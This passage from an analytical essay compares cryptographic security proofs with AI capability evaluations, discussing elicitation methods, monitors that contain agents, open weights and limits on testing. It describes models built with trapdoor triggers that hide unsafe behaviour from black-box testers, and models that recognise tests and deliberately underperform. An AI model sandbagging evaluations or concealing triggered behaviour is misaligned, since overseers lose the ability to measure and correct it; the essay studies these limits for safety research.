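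This version fails because the adversary may be any efficient program, including one that can complete T without help. It could put the solution in the prompt and ask the AI model to copy it, and every model that can copy text would fail. The rule against trivial wins would have to exclude such prompts, but Villa and colleagues use it only against tampering with the training data. A prompt with the whole solution is easy to exclude, but someone would have to decide whether half a solution, or a good hint, is too much. Greenblatt and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they defined a capability by what a "reasonable" prompt brings out.

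Dongol's method can't produce a capability claim about the AI model, because it allows for the worst possible model, which may be able to do anything. The method can still limit what the whole system does. For example, an agent with no means of sending messages can't send any, however skilled the model is. This limit depends on the assumption that every action passes through the monitor. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the corresponding assumption about network access was false. Dongol adds that a monitor that denies every action is trivially secure, so someone must check separately that the agent is still useful.

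### What the two kinds of claim share

A security proof and a bounded capability claim both cover methods that nobody has tried, and a single successful method can refute either. But refuting a claim about a success rate may take repeated success with the same method. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so one success would not refute a claimed limit of 5%.

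Both also describe a system that may differ from the real one. Böhme distinguishes properties that nobody thought to require from properties that people defined too narrowly. The image-cropping tool that Google gave Android phones in 2018 lacked a property of the first kind, because nobody had required it to delete the part of the image that the user cut off. Five years later, researchers found that the saved file still contained that part, which might show a credit card number.

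Both mistakes have counterparts in AI evaluation, which Böhme does not discuss. Evaluators may not think of a danger, or they may test for it with a benchmark that is too narrow. A model could then fail every task in the benchmark and still have the dangerous skill, much as a program can satisfy a written security rule and still leak.

### The source of the bound

The largest difference is that cryptographers derive the limit on an attacker from the difficulty of a named problem, such as factoring, whereas the claim that an AI model can't attack a power station isn't based on any comparable problem.

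Computationally hard problems can give firm results about AI testing, but the known results show limits on what testers can detect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies AI models that behave safely unless they meet a trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a million test prompts, a tester who draws prompts at random needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. Choosing the prompts cleverly may not help. Srivastava describes a model built on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Someone who holds the secret can trigger the model's unsafe behaviour every time, but an efficient tester who sees only the model's answers has almost no chance of distinguishing it from a safe model.

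The result applies to a model built to defeat its testers, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. It concerns unsafe behaviour, but the same construction could presumably hide a skill. The result therefore rules out a general theorem that enough prompting will reveal whatever a model can do, if such functions exist.

A second difference is that people design ciphers, whereas AI models acquire their skills in training. The proof for counter mode follows the scheme step by step. Nobody can yet work through an AI model's weights in the same way to derive a limit on its skills.

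This contrast is weaker for AES, which people trust only because capable cryptanalysts have attacked it and failed. An AI model is therefore more like AES than like counter mode, and the fair comparison is between failed attacks on AES and failed attempts to elicit a skill from a model. AES has hardly changed since its designers published it in 1998, so every failed attack is evidence of its security. But developers now replace their leading AI models within months, and failing to elicit a skill from one model is weak evidence that its successor lacks it.

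### Open attack and restricted access

Cryptographers have long preferred to publish their designs. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the nineteenth century that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, states the idea in its modern form: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

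The statement also shows that this kind of trust can be misplaced. The weaknesses that the two companies reported to the US government "have always existed", but years of public study had not revealed them.

Outsiders have had far less opportunity to test leading AI models than to test cryptographic schemes. Charnock and colleagues report that no external evaluators have yet tested a closed model with full access to its internal values, although such access has proved very useful with open models. Evaluators also usually get only days or weeks with a model before its release, whereas cryptanalysts had years to study HAWK.

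Publishing the weights would allow the same scrutiny, but it carries a risk that publishing a cipher doesn't. A cipher's users can reveal the whole design because they keep a separate key secret. An AI model has no such key, so the weights that outsiders would need to study are also everything a hostile user needs. This contrast is an inference, but it explains why Kerckhoffs's principle gives AI developers less guidance than it gives cryptographers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* itself stresses that transparency doesn't require disclosing every detail.

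### What happens after a claim fails

Users can replace a cryptographic scheme that fails, but nobody can recall published model weights. This is a difference of degree, because replacing cryptography is slow and doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. SSH servers, for example, were left unpatched after 2009. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

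An AI model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to correct than most cryptography, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. Only open-weight models lack this advantage.

### When the tested object can respond to the test

A cipher computes the same function for a tester as for an attacker, but an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that a model that can tell apart every pair of inputs a weaker model can tell apart can, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's answers. No behavioural test can then distinguish the two, however hard the questions or elaborate the scaffold. A safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

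The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but a real model might be unable to work it out. It also concerns the ability to notice differences, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. Fine-tuning partly gets around the theorem because it changes the model, and in the password experiments it often recovered what researchers had hidden. Evidence from inside the model may also help, but only if it reveals differences that don't show in the model's answers.

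Cryptographers usually deal with participants who may cheat by trying to protect everyone else from whatever the cheat does, without measuring what the cheat knows. Dongol treats the AI model the same way, and this approach is probably the part of cryptography that carries over best. It supports claims about containment, which remain useful when nobody can establish what the model cannot do.

### Does the comparison flatter AI evaluation?

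One objection is that cryptographic language makes AI evaluation look more rigorous than it is. A capability claim that specifies a class of methods, a budget and a limit τ looks like a theorem but has no proof. Herley and van Oorschot complain that people treat even proofs as guarantees about real systems. Readers could make the same mistake about a capability claim, with less justification.

The usual reply is that stated assumptions are useful even without a proof. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation method affected results much more than changing the model version. A reader who doesn't know the elicitation method can't tell whether a score reflects the method or the model. Explicit assumptions also make a claim easier to correct. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, anyone could see that the assumption of an isolated test environment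 had failed.

But a list of assumptions is more useful with a proof that they are sufficient for the claim. AI evaluators lack such a proof, so they can list every condition that seems relevant and still miss one, such as how a token budget is divided among attempts.

A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks that forecasts with a stated probability are achievable, but strict guarantees that would survive future elicitation methods are not. For example, a developer might predict with 95% confidence that nobody will raise a model above a certain level within a year. Such a forecast doesn't depend on a computationally hard problem, and outsiders can check a series of them by seeing whether about one in twenty fails. However, they would have to wait for the results, and a few dozen forecasts about ordinary skills would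 provide little evidence about a rare and catastrophic one.

The objection is right that a developer who calls an evaluation a "proof" or a "guarantee" claims support the evaluation doesn't have. It is weaker against the comparison itself, because cryptography has an unflattering record of failures despite correct proofs. A capability claim has no proof and usually a much shorter history of attempts to refute it, so readers have reason to trust it less than they would trust a new cipher.
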